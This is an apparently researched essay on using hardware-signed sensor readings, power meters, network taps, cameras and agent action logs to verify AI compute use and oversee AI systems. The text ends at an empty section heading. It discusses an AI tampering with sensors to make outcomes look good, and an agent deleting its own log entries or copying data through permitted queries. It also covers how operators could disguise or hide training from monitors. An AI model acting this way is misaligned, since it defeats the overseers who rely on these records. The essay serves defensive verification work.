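# Whether hardware-authenticated sensor data can ground trustworthy monitoring of AI systems

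## What a signed sensor reading is supposed to prove

An authenticated reading is a measurement signed with a cryptographic key held in the sensor. The sensor may be a camera, a power meter or a network tap (which copies the data passing along a cable). The signature lets someone check that nobody has altered the reading since the sensor took it, even if they were not present at the time and have no reason to trust whoever passed it on.

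People were monitoring parties they didn't trust long before AI. *Monitoring Systems*, a chapter in an early edition of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, discusses electricity meters, the tachographs that record European truck drivers' speed and hours, and the sensors that the International Atomic Energy Agency places in nuclear facilities to log movements of fissile material. An electricity meter is usually on the premises of the customer, who gains if it reads low, and a tachograph travels with the driver whose hours it records. Such readings also have to serve as evidence, because one side may replay an old message or falsely accuse the other of doing so.

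Proposals for overseeing AI now use the same kinds of device. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) suggests linking signed statements from a data centre's chips to security cameras and access controls, so that outsiders such as regulators could check how the centre is set up and what it runs.

### The vault and the data centre

Two different worries lie behind these proposals. One is that people may judge an AI system by measurements that its own actions can affect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, illustrates this with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many locks and traps, often in combinations too complicated for people to follow. The system includes a predictor, a learned model that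 takes in the footage so far from the vault's camera and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera would record next. People rate such footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted footage rates best.

That procedure rates a sequence of actions by the footage, not by whether the diamond is still there. A sequence that stops the thief gets the same rating as one that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal or corrupts the camera, if the footage looks the same. Sensor tampering means any action that makes readings look good without bringing about the good outcome they are meant to show.

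In the retelling by Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. A camera that signed its footage would put valid signatures on its images of that photograph. The essay lists an "un-hackable" camera among the first things to try in a real vault, but sets it aside because the vault stands for all situations in which people cannot be sure of their information channels. Christiano and colleagues also focus on a different problem, which is training the system to report what its predictor already represents about the diamond. Better cameras are a side issue for both, but they would be the obvious starting point for anyone running such a vault.

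The other worry is about people, specifically what the operator of a data centre does with its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, calls the party under inspection the Prover and the party that checks its claims the Verifier. The Prover may be a company or a government, and the Verifier a government body or a third party. The Prover declares its work, and the Verifier then has to establish that this work followed the agreed rules and that the chips did nothing else on a large scale, by which the paper means thousands of high-end chips running for months.

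Power meters could help find undeclared work. According to Baker and colleagues, such work might slow the declared jobs, make the chips use more power than those jobs need, or produce a detailed pattern of power draw that does not fit them. But a Prover has reason to fear that the Verifier's meter is also a device for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend simple, open designs that both sides have examined.

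### One reading, from event to conclusion

The vault's camera and the data centre's meter are each one step between an event and what a person comes to believe about it.

| Link | Camera in the vault | Power meter in the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The diamond stays or goes | The chips run declared or undeclared work |
| Physical signal | Light enters the lens | Current flows in the cable that the meter monitors |
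| Digital value | Pixels | A figure in kilowatts |
| Signature | The camera's key signs the frame | The meter's key signs the figure |
| Delivery | The frame reaches the people who judge it | The figure reaches the Verifier |
| Conclusion | "The diamond is safe" | "The chips ran only what the Prover declared" |

Suppose the event is a training job that a server runs at noon and that the Prover has not declared. The meter receives only the current in the supply cable, which is an incomplete trace of the job even when nobody cheats. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a working version of this part of the chain, with a current probe on the auxiliary supply of one NVIDIA H200, a processor for data-centre AI work. The probe missed whatever the processor drew through its motherboard slot. It also had no voltage channel, so it measured current rather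 than power. A dishonest operator can widen such gaps. Anderson mentions bypass switches wired across household electricity meters, for example. Signal injection, in which an attacker uses light, sound or radio waves to make a sensor output a false value, also happens before the reading is signed.

Electronics then turn the signal into numbers. Kimpson's probe gave 50 millivolts per ampere, and a 16-bit digitiser sampled that voltage 199,808 times a second. The digitiser had no filter in front of it, so fluctuations too fast for this sampling rate appeared in the data as slower ones. While the processor was idle, these false fluctuations may have had up to 13 times the variance of the real signal in the recorded band. In a finished meter, software would then average the samples and apply a calibration factor to get a figure such as 6.2 kilowatts, which would be wrong if the factor were wrong,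 even if the samples were perfect.

Signing starts only at this point. The meter assembles a message m, which might contain its serial number, a counter, the time and the 6.2-kilowatt reading. A hash function H turns m into a short string of fixed length, h = H(m). In practice, any change to m changes h, and nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same h. The meter then computes a digital signature, s = Sign(k, h), where k is a private key that should never leave the device. Anyone with the matching public key K can run Verify(K, m, s), which accepts if k signed exactly this m and otherwise rejects. Making a valid s without k would take an infeasible amount of computation. Because the only key the check needs is K, the Verifier can let a third party check the reading without enabling them to forge new ones.

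Hashes are also useful without signatures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that gives the Verifier hashes of the traffic in and out of a data centre instead of the traffic itself. This keeps the Prover's secrets hidden from the Verifier's staff. A secure computer cluster that the Verifier trusts later receives both the hashes and the original data.

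The signed reading then travels to the Verifier, probably over a network that the Prover controls. The Prover cannot change the figure without failing the signature check, but it can withhold the message, delay it or resend an old one. The counter exposes gaps and repeats. The Verifier can also send a challenge, an unpredictable value that the meter must include in m before signing, so that the Prover cannot answer with an old message. Anderson describes burglar alarm companies that use similar methods. Some send random challenges to the controller in a vault, while others receive a continuous coded sequence and assume an attack if it stops. A correct answer to a challenge is evidence that someone used the key after the challenge was sent. Whether the meter also took a new measurement depends on its software, which could in principle attach the new challenge to an old figure.

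The Verifier must now draw a conclusion from the figure, and Kimpson's experiment shows some of what can go right and wrong in doing so. His monitor split the record into five-second windows of just under a million samples each, reduced each window to 25 numbers, and scored them with a statistical model fitted only to recordings of declared work. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference (the running of a finished model), with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm meant only that the processor's work was unlike the declared work, and undeclared computing unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time.

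The monitor could also fail unnoticed. Its alarm threshold was based on 340 windows of recorded declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to that set, detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work fell to zero, and the monitor raised no false alarms that might have exposed the problem. All the current traces in the test were genuine, so signing them would not have prevented the failure.

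These results cover one small model on one processor, with an operator who did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson also assumes that the Verifier controls the probe and that the operator cannot touch it. (The paper uses "signature" to mean the current pattern typical of a workload, and nothing in the set-up is cryptographically signed.) The experiment is therefore good evidence that current readings can be informative if the earlier links hold, but it did not test whether those links would hold in a building that the Prover runs.

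### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature on the figure of 6.2 kilowatts is evidence that the figure has not changed since it was signed and that the signer could use key k. That the signer was the meter is a further assumption. Anderson describes alarm controllers whose secret key was the serial number on the box, which also appeared on invoices and purchase orders. A thief who learned the number could, for about $200, set up a duplicate controller that kept reporting that all was well.

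Tachograph fraud gives a rough idea of how much cheating happens outside the part of a system that cryptography protects. Anderson cites a 1998 survey of 1,060 convictions of drivers and operators. About 70% of the offences involved no tampering. Typically, two drivers met halfway and swapped trucks, so that each had charts suggesting he had spent every other night away from home when he had in fact driven back. The instruments worked properly, but an inspector would draw a false conclusion from the charts. About 20% of the offences involved the instrument's power and signal supply, including its cables and seals, and about 6% involved the instrument itself. Electronic devices spliced into the cable accounted for under 1%, but convictions include only the frauds that someone caught and proved, and observers believed these devices were much more common.

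European legislators responded to the spliced-in devices by requiring encryption between the gearbox sensor and the recording unit. This protects the cable, but it doesn't stop someone from unscrewing the sensor by a tenth of an inch, after which it stops producing pulses, as if the truck were parked. It also does nothing about the two drivers. A data-centre operator has other motives and far greater resources than a truck driver, so the proportions may not carry over, but the places where cheating can occur do.

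### Attestation, roots of trust and tampering

Other techniques can verify some of what the signature leaves open. One is attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about its own identity and the software it is running. Aarne gives the example of a processor that can show a third party that it is a real NVIDIA chip with the latest security updates. In a meter, attestation would let the Verifier check that the program that turned the samples into 6.2 kilowatts had not been substituted, but it would not reveal that the meter was on the wrong cable.

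Attestation depends on a component that examines the software before it runs and signs the result. Engineers call this component the root of trust. It is often a small piece of permanent start-up code together with the circuitry that stores the key. If it is corrupt, no statement built on it can be trusted. Every later check assumes that it works correctly, so those checks cannot verify it. Confidence in it has to come from outside the chain of signatures, for instance from examining its design or supervising the factory.

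Physical protection comes in three easily confused kinds. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open or alter, which only delays an attacker. A tamper-evident device shows signs of interference that an inspector can find. One example is the wire and lead seal on a tachograph's gearbox sensor, though Anderson reports that truckers bribed fitters to attach the wire so that it would loosen instead of breaking. Such evidence is only as reliable as the people who fit and inspect the seals, so Baker and colleagues pair tamper-evident enclosures with routine inspection of a random sample. A tamper-responding device detects interference and erases its keys before anyone can take them. An intruder may still destroy the device but cannot use its keys to sign further readings.

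### A question with an answer

Someone designing a scheme to oversee AI with authenticated readings can ask which links between the event and the conclusion they can secure, against whom, and on what assumptions. This question is more tractable than whether such readings can ground oversight at all, and a yes or no answer to the latter would be of little use to the designer.

Suppose the meter generates its key inside a tamper-responding case, runs attested software and receives a fresh challenge for each reading. This setup protects the reading from the data centre's own staff between the point where it becomes a digital value and its delivery, assuming that the manufacturer kept no copy of the key and that the attested program is sound. It does not protect the cable or establish what 6.2 kilowatts implies. The protection also depends on who the adversary is. If the Prover is a state whose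 own industry made the chip, the assumption about the manufacturer is the first that can no longer be relied on.

The assumptions are harder even to write down in the vault example. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting physical facts about transistors that humans don't understand, under conditions that look harmless to humans. Nobody can list the defences that such an adversary would have to overcome, so critics object that calling the camera tamper-proof assumes what is in doubt.

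## Decide what must be observed, and who might falsify it

Where to place sensors depends on which claim an overseer wants to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and the United Kingdom's voluntary scheme all rely on what developers report about their own computing. None has an independent technical way to confirm those figures or detect an omitted training run. Sensors could provide part of that verification.

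### Three claims and what each requires

An overseer needs very different measurements depending on whether it wants to check for undeclared training runs, undeclared work of any kind in a particular data centre, or unauthorised actions by an AI agent (a system that runs commands and calls other software).

| Claim | What someone would have to measure | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has carried out an undeclared training run | The use of every large group of AI chips | Chips in buildings that the overseer does not know about |
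| This data centre ran only declared workloads | The total computing done there, and the computing that each declared job needed | Whether the declared jobs obeyed the rules |
| The agent took no unauthorised action | Each action, the agent responsible and the permission it had | Effects outside the recorded channels |

The middle row needs a qualification, because a Prover can describe a job truthfully and still break a rule. For instance, it could openly declare training data that contains prohibited biological sequences and hope nobody notices. A meter can't detect this, so someone has to examine the data. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the problem into four checks: whether declared work took place as described, whether it followed the rules, whether known data centres did anything else, and whether unknown data centres exist. Because a Prover needs to evade only one check, Baker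 and colleagues assume that the chance of catching a violation is roughly that of the weakest check. They add that several small violations could still combine into a large one.

Agents also differ from training runs in scale. A forbidden training run may occupy thousands of chips for months, but no power meter would register a forbidden command that takes a second on a machine that is already busy.

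### What each instrument records

The chips themselves hold the most detailed record. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre processor, already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss mechanisms that might also report a chip's location and the make-up of its cluster. But Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for metering against a hostile operator, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also warns that an operator can spoof or replay what the chip reports.

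*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses only such counters to separate training from other work, including when the operator tries to deceive it. Even a classifier that recognised every disguised job would fail if the operator could replace the counter values before they reached it. Baker and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement, in which a chip starts only with approved system software and that software signs a certificate for every job. The Verifier would also need assurance that no certificates were missing. A flaw in the chips' security features could mean replacing the chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost about $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

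A network tap can capture a job's code and data, which a power reading cannot. How much it captures depends on its position. Neighbouring chips exchange data at terabytes a second over proprietary links, and tapping these would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in use. Links between servers are roughly a tenth as fast and easier to tap, but less of the computation crosses them. Even on these links, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to keep a random sample or process the data immediately. Encrypted traffic is useless unless the Prover shares the key. Baker and colleagues also list the analysis as an unsolved problem, because nobody has a method for proving from such traffic that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else.

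Analog sensors measure power, temperature or electromagnetic fields from outside the chip, so the measurement does not depend on the operator's software. Gargiulo used the power draw of a single H200 to distinguish training from inference and from computing unrelated to AI, with 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier. The optimiser update, the step that adjusts the model's weights, made training especially recognisable. Gargiulo also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four different ways, but does not claim that they test evasion comprehensively.

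A single power meter for a whole building may also help detect AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power draw of a data centre whose chips train a model in step with one another. Power draw then rises and falls with each iteration, at a rate that drifts over time. The detection method tracked this rate with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable path of a changing quantity through noisy measurements. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs against a background of declared inference, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It needed only two samples a second.

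Only one of the eight hiding strategies tested evaded the method. It varied the amount of work per iteration, and in its most extreme form it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, and in small-scale training the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. These results are encouraging for a modest meter, but they come from simulated data, and a real operator may find a strategy that wasn't tested.

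Even a perfect classifier of power readings would identify only the type of work. Baker and colleagues consider this too coarse for rules that permit some kinds of training and forbid others.

Cameras in a data centre can show that someone removed a chip, opened a cabinet or moved a meter to another cable, but they don't record computation. Baker and colleagues include them as a supplement that mainly protects other equipment. Cameras also miss anything outside the frame and anything a person does through a remote login.

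An agent action log is a software record of the instructions an agent received, the commands it ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent. Of the instruments discussed here, it connects an action most directly with the agent that took it and the task the agent had. But if an agent writes and runs a script, a log of commands would show that the script started, and perhaps not which programs it launched or what it sent over the network. The log is also often on the same machine as the agent, and if the agent's account has permission to edit the log, the agent can delete even the entry showing that the script started.

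Signing the log entries would expose later changes to them, as long as the agent cannot use the key, but it would not reveal an action that was never logged. It is therefore better to record actions at a point the agent has to go through, such as a separate server that carries out its commands or relays its traffic, and to keep the key there. Someone also has to compare the log with the agent's permissions, which can be difficult. For example, an agent with legitimate access to a database could copy all of it through individually permitted queries.

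### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the options for overseeing large-scale computing into six layers. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could, if fully implemented, carry out all four of their checks without the other layers. Three layers are technical: security features inside AI chips, network taps and analog sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

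The technical layers involve more than their names suggest. For example, the layer built on analog sensors needs power meters, trusted computers that re-run samples of the declared work, and a way to track AI chips from the factory to their destruction.

Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attacker, and they conclude that the on-chip and off-chip layers will probably remain circumventable until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The layers that rely on people could start sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and any of them might report a violation. It is unclear how well this would work, since a violator could confine the secret to a small, carefully vetted group. Fewer people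 may also know enough to report anything as AI takes over more of the engineering.

In a 2026 review, Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. Tamper-resistant meters inside chips still lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms will take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it will take another four years before enough chips have them. Power monitoring is already usable for coarse detection, but Ansari noted in April that no published study had measured how often it would raise false alarms about training. Kimpson and colleagues have since estimated that rate in a simulation, but it has not been measured in a working data centre.

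Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more optimistic about buildings already under supervision, where they expect inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and on-chip mechanisms to be sufficient together. However, their argument relies on overseers cutting the power as a last resort if monitoring leaves doubt. The ability to cut power is a good reason to think overseers could stop a violation in such a building, but it is not evidence that the sensors would detect one.

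### Compute accounting, step by step

A Verifier who cannot recognise every forbidden job might still show that the chips had no time to run one. Compute accounting aims to do this by checking that the computing work measured in a data centre matches the work that the Prover declared. The first version that Baker and colleagues describe works as follows.

1. The Verifier counts the hours for which chips were active, using electricity meters on the units that supply each server. Inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.
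2. The Prover declares every job, including the model, data and code, through a system that keeps them confidential.
3. The Verifier re-runs random segments of these jobs on trusted computers to see whether they produce the declared results.
4. The Verifier works out how many operations the jobs required and converts that number into chip-hours.
5. The Verifier subtracts the result from the active hours. During the remaining hours, the chips may have done something else.

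The conversion in step 4 is the difficult part. If the declared jobs required N operations, and each chip could perform at most R operations an hour, the jobs account for N / (R × u) chip-hours, where u is the utilisation, the share of the chip's theoretical peak that goes into the job's own operations. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the skill of the programmers. Baker and colleagues want the Verifier to assume a high value, so that a Prover cannot gain hidden time by being more efficient than expected.

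Another version estimates the number of operations from power draw. In principle, the total is the integral of P(t) × e(t) over time, where P is the power and e is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. But e changes with the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and temperature, so the same power curve may fit several jobs. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. The first server's power draw is consistent with 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second's with 200 of A or 100 of B. A Prover that ran B on the first server and A on the second could claim the reverse, reporting 100 operations on each instead of 200 and hiding half of the work. The Verifier can respond by rejecting combinations that are needlessly inefficient.

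Another version compares each chip's detailed power pattern with the pattern expected from its declared job. It would fail if a Prover could complete the job in fewer chip-hours and still reproduce the pattern, which nobody has yet ruled out.

A Prover can also cheat in its declarations by overstating how much honest work it did. It might declare the same job twice, or submit code full of pointless calculations that it never ran. Duplicates are fairly easy to find, but Baker and colleagues expect padded code to be harder to detect.

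### What a gap of 5% could contain

Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation for 90 days, and each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose also that the declared jobs account for 95% of the work.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active time | 100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours | 216 million chip-hours |
| Operations in one chip-hour | 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ |
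| Total operations | 216 million × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | about 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Unaccounted time | 5% of 216 million | 10.8 million chip-hours |
| Operations that could be hidden | 10.8 million × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Even if every meter reading in this example is authentic, the gap exceeds the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It is also about 27 times the 5.8 × 10²³ operations that Ansari cites for training the language model BLOOM. To keep the gap below the EU threshold, the Verifier would have to account for nearly 97% of the work.

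The gap is equivalent to 5,000 chips running for three months, which is already large-scale computing by Baker and colleagues' definition. How much it matters depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten found proposed bans with thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The hidden capacity would be 16 times the lowest threshold but under 2% of the highest. The gap also shows only that a violation was possible, since failed jobs, poorly optimised code or measurement error could produce the same 5%.

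A wrong assumption about utilisation can be a bigger problem than the 5%. Suppose the Verifier assumes 40% but the Prover's engineers have secretly reached 50%. The declared jobs then take only 164 million chip-hours. The accounts still show 10.8 million hours missing, but the Prover has 52 million to spare, enough for about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the Verifier assumes 50% to be safe, an honest Prover who reaches only 40% will appear unable to explain 20% of its active hours. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such a Prover technical help to improve efficiency, perhaps with payment, though they acknowledge that this would transfer technology.

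### Data centres without sensors

All of this applies only to buildings where the Verifier has installed equipment. Even *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, whose gateway is meant to cover all of a cluster's traffic, leaves undeclared data centres out of scope.

Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate how many chips might be unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their owners. It had located the facilities for only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of the other 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million chips without a known owner. That figure is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and there is no reason to suppose that all these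 chips are in one place. It is about 200 times the 5,000 chips in the example above.

Hidden data centres are easier to find when they are large. Satellite images usually reveal a site with 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. One image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. If the owner is actively hiding the site, they cannot rule out that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape detection.

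A developer might also divide a training run among several cloud providers. Ansari cites a calculation that splits BLOOM's training into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each, none of which would look unusual to the provider hosting it. Signed readings from every provider would not reveal the full run unless the providers shared information. Sensors are of limited help here, and the main remedy is to track new chips from the factory, since production is still concentrated in a few companies.

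### Four adversaries

The designer also has to decide who might falsify the readings. Ansari ranks adversaries by their resources, from companies to well-funded non-state groups to states. Adversaries also differ in their access, so it is useful to distinguish the AI system, the operator, an insider and a state.

An AI system can normally act only through software. It cannot move a meter to another cable, although it might persuade someone to do so. Simple sensors are therefore a fairly strong defence if their keys and programs are beyond its reach. However, they reveal little about what an agent did. Action logs would show this, but they are the records an agent is most likely to be able to alter. The problem is worse if the same system also maintains the data centre's monitoring software.

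The operator controls the building and its power, cables and network. It also decides what to declare and how to write its programs, so it can produce misleading readings without touching a sensor, as in the experiments with disguised training. Ansari expects commercial operators to prefer such methods and attacks on weak firmware to physical attacks on chips. Signed firmware and properly enforced start-up checks could in principle stop the firmware attacks, but not disguised workloads.

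An insider has legitimate access and misuses it. A technician might take a bribe to reroute a cable without the operator's knowledge, or an inspector might overlook a broken seal. Such misuse is harder when representatives of both sides are present. Dividing the work so that no employee understands much of the system also limits the harm one person can do. However, it conflicts with the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues recommend, because employees who know less are less able to notice a violation.

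A state can direct the chip designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and its customers to deceive the Verifier together. Several security experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually consider, in which at least one of these parties is trustworthy. According to Ansari, state laboratories can modify the circuits of an individual chip, but modifying thousands would be too expensive. A backdoor added during design or manufacture is the greater danger because it would be in every chip of a production run.

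O'Gara and colleagues still list protection against physical tampering by states as an open challenge. Ansari argues for a more modest standard, modelled on nuclear inspections, under which a state may succeed in attacking its own chips but leaves traces that inspectors can later find. That standard works only while the state keeps letting inspectors in.

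## Sign the reading inside the sensor

Anyone who controls the hardware or software between a sensor and the component that signs its readings can change the readings before they are signed, and the signatures will still be valid. This is the main reason to sign as early as possible. The Verifier also needs to know whose key made the signature, what software was using the key, and when.

### From the factory to the check

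At the factory, each meter gets a private key k and a matching public key K, and the manufacturer signs a certificate stating that K belongs to a meter of this model with this serial number. Without the certificate, the Verifier couldn't tell whether a reading was signed by the meter or by a laptop using a key the Prover had generated.

It also matters who has seen k. According to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*, the key in the camera sensors of Apple's newest phones is created during manufacture and stays inside the sensor. If a factory instead kept a list of the keys it loaded into its meters, anyone who stole the list could build clones whose signatures would look genuine. Some companies certify devices after selling them. According to The Phoblographer, Nikon's customers request a certificate online and load it into the camera, while Leica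 adds a dedicated chip to its cameras.

When the meter starts up, permanent code computes a hash w of the program it is about to run and stores w where that program cannot overwrite it. If the meter skipped this step, the Prover could install firmware that multiplies every reading by 0.8 and signs the result with the genuine key. Permanent code must compute the hash because altered firmware could report the hash of the original program. Some devices also refuse to run unapproved software. But w stays the same if an attacker takes over the program while it is running. *Presence attestation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about start-up measurements in ordinary processors.

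The Verifier then sends a challenge r. The meter combines w and r with the reading, the time and its serial number in one message, and signs the whole message. Without r, the Prover could save the message from a quiet night and submit it again after a busy one. The other items also have to be in the same signed message. If w were sent separately, for example, the Prover could pair a reading from altered firmware with the w of an unaltered meter.

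The time of a reading is hard to establish, because the device's clock may be wrong or its owner may have reset it. A Prover who could set the clock forward might record a quiet night in advance and have it stamped with a later date. Canon launched an authentication system for news photographers in May 2026, and warns in a footnote to the announcement that the capture time comes from the camera's own clock and may not match the actual time. Canon's system also adds timestamps from outside authorities, but these show only that a file existed by the stamped time, not how much earlier the camera made it.

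Apple (2026) uses two timestamps instead of the phone's clock to date a photo. The phone fetches a signed timestamp from Apple's servers about every 15 minutes and puts the latest one into the record of each photo, which sets the earliest possible time of capture. After the exposure it fetches another, which sets the latest possible time. An offline phone can add the second timestamp later, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), but this widens the range of possible capture times.

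A meter with a permanent connection could work without a trusted clock. If the Verifier sends the challenge r at noon and receives the answer a second later, the meter must have signed within that second. The measurement is also that recent if the approved program takes a new one for each challenge.

Finally, the Verifier checks the signature with K, follows the certificates from K back to a manufacturer's key it already trusts, and compares w with the hash of the approved program. It also checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate (declared it invalid before it expires). Without this check, the Verifier would keep accepting signatures from a key the manufacturer knows was stolen.

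### Sensor, camera or computer

Cameras are a useful test of this procedure because several companies already sell models that sign their images. Most follow the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard, which attaches a signed record of origin and later edits to an image. Fast Company's *Scientists have designed a way to save our brains* explains that the usual design is vulnerable because the camera's main processor signs whatever image data arrives over an internal connection. Feeding synthetic video into that connection would be difficult, but the processor would sign it as genuine.

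A prototype from ETH Zurich eliminates that connection by signing the reading inside the sensor chip. IOB's *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), an announcement by a Basel eye-research institute that helped develop the chip, names Fernando Cardes García as the first author. The research appeared in *Nature Electronics*, according to *Νέο τσιπ αναγνωρίζει τα deepfakes*, a report by the Greek news site Dnews. His laboratory had previously built sensors that record electrical signals from living cells. The method could in theory work in any sensor, including a power meter. The researchers had applied for a patent, but the chip was not yet on the market.

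A signature made inside a camera sensor covers raw output, which is not a viewable picture, and any processing that makes it viewable invalidates the signature. Apple announced a two-stage solution for the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. The sensor signs the raw pixels immediately after capture, in a mode that prevents its firmware from changing them. Apple's cloud service later checks that signature, turns the pixels into a photograph and signs the result.

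Viewers of the photograph therefore rely on Apple's cloud as well as on the sensor. Apple says that experts can examine the processing software (quoted in Tsai 2026, *Apple Reference Image*), but so far the claims about the system's security come only from Apple.

Another option is to put the sensor and all the processing into one sealed module, as *ProvCam* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proposes for video.

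| Where the device signs | What has to work correctly | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Application on a phone or computer | The application, operating system, drivers and camera | Alter or invent the data anywhere before the application signs it |
| Main processor of the camera | The processor, its firmware, the sensor and the connection between them | Replace the sensor or feed false data into the connection |
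| Sealed camera module | The sensor, processing circuits and controller in the module | Break into the module |
| Sensor chip | The chip, and whatever later processes its raw data | Break into the chip, or interfere with later processing that nobody checks |

A power meter has a milder version of Apple's difficulty, because software has to average and calibrate its samples. The meter could sign the raw samples and leave the processing to the Verifier, who would then not have to trust the meter's software. However, raw samples reveal much more about the Prover's work than one figure in kilowatts, so a Prover worried about espionage may prefer a meter that does more of the processing before it signs.

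### ProvCam

Liu and colleagues assume that the forger owns the camera and can take over its operating system, replace the sensor with a device that supplies fake video, or alter data on the connections between chips. A Prover whose building houses the Verifier's camera is in much the same position as this forger. Liu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the chip package, and they trust the manufacturer to install the keys.

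Liu and colleagues designed ProvCam to shrink the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. The best existing designs sign video in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data. But the sensor is outside that processor, and the video passes through ordinary memory before it is compressed. The protected area also contains an operating system and drivers, which attackers have broken into before. Liu and colleagues estimate that such a design has roughly 680,000 lines of software code. ProvCam has about 68,000, of which 60,000 belong to a standard library that the finished program uses only in part.

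The ProvCam module contains the sensor, an image processor, a video encoder, hashing circuits and a small controller that holds the key. One uncompressed frame can take up 10 megabytes, so storing frames inside the module would be expensive. ProvCam instead stores them in the phone's ordinary memory, which it treats as untrusted. One circuit hashes each frame as it leaves the module, and another hashes it when it returns. If the two hashes differ, the module does not sign the video.

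At first the hashes differed even when nobody had altered the frame, because the image processor wrote pixels row by row and the encoder read them in blocks. Liu and colleagues added a small buffer that puts the pixels back into their original order before the second hash. At 720p, this buffer is 45 times smaller than one that holds a whole frame.

The module also hashes each compressed frame fₙ and links it to all the earlier ones, roughly as cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, H(fₙ)). Changing, removing or reordering any frame changes the final value, which the module signs. If recording stops partway through a frame, the module leaves that frame out because it has not finished checking it. Someone who has only an excerpt cannot verify it, which would be inconvenient for a surveillance camera that runs for months. Liu and colleagues mention that a tree of hashes would solve this but have not built one.

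Ordinary camera drivers would have made the trusted computing base large again, so the manufacturer records the commands the drivers send to start, run and stop the camera, and the controller replays them. As a result, ProvCam can sign video in only one fixed configuration. In any other configuration it works as a normal camera and signs nothing, and it must reset completely to switch modes.

The prototype recorded 720p video at 60 frames a second, about as fast as the same equipment without the security features. These features would add an estimated 53.8 million transistors, about a third of a percent of the number in a phone's main chip. Buffering whole frames would have raised that to 181.7 million. The features added 0.587 watts to a baseline of 5.274 watts, which is about 5 extra kilowatt-hours a year for a camera that runs continuously. Each recording used another 0.719 joules, mostly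 to produce the signed report.

This overhead would hardly matter in a data centre, and a power meter could be even simpler. ProvCam's circuits hashed 82.9 megabytes of raw video a second, more than 200 times the output of the current probe in Kimpson's experiment. The evidence for ProvCam's security is weaker than the evidence for its low overhead. The prototype ran on a development board, without the sealed package that is supposed to prevent attackers from replacing the sensor or tapping the connections. ProvCam also does not detect a staged scene, such as a fake video playing on a screen in front of the lens.

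### A valid signature on a fake photograph

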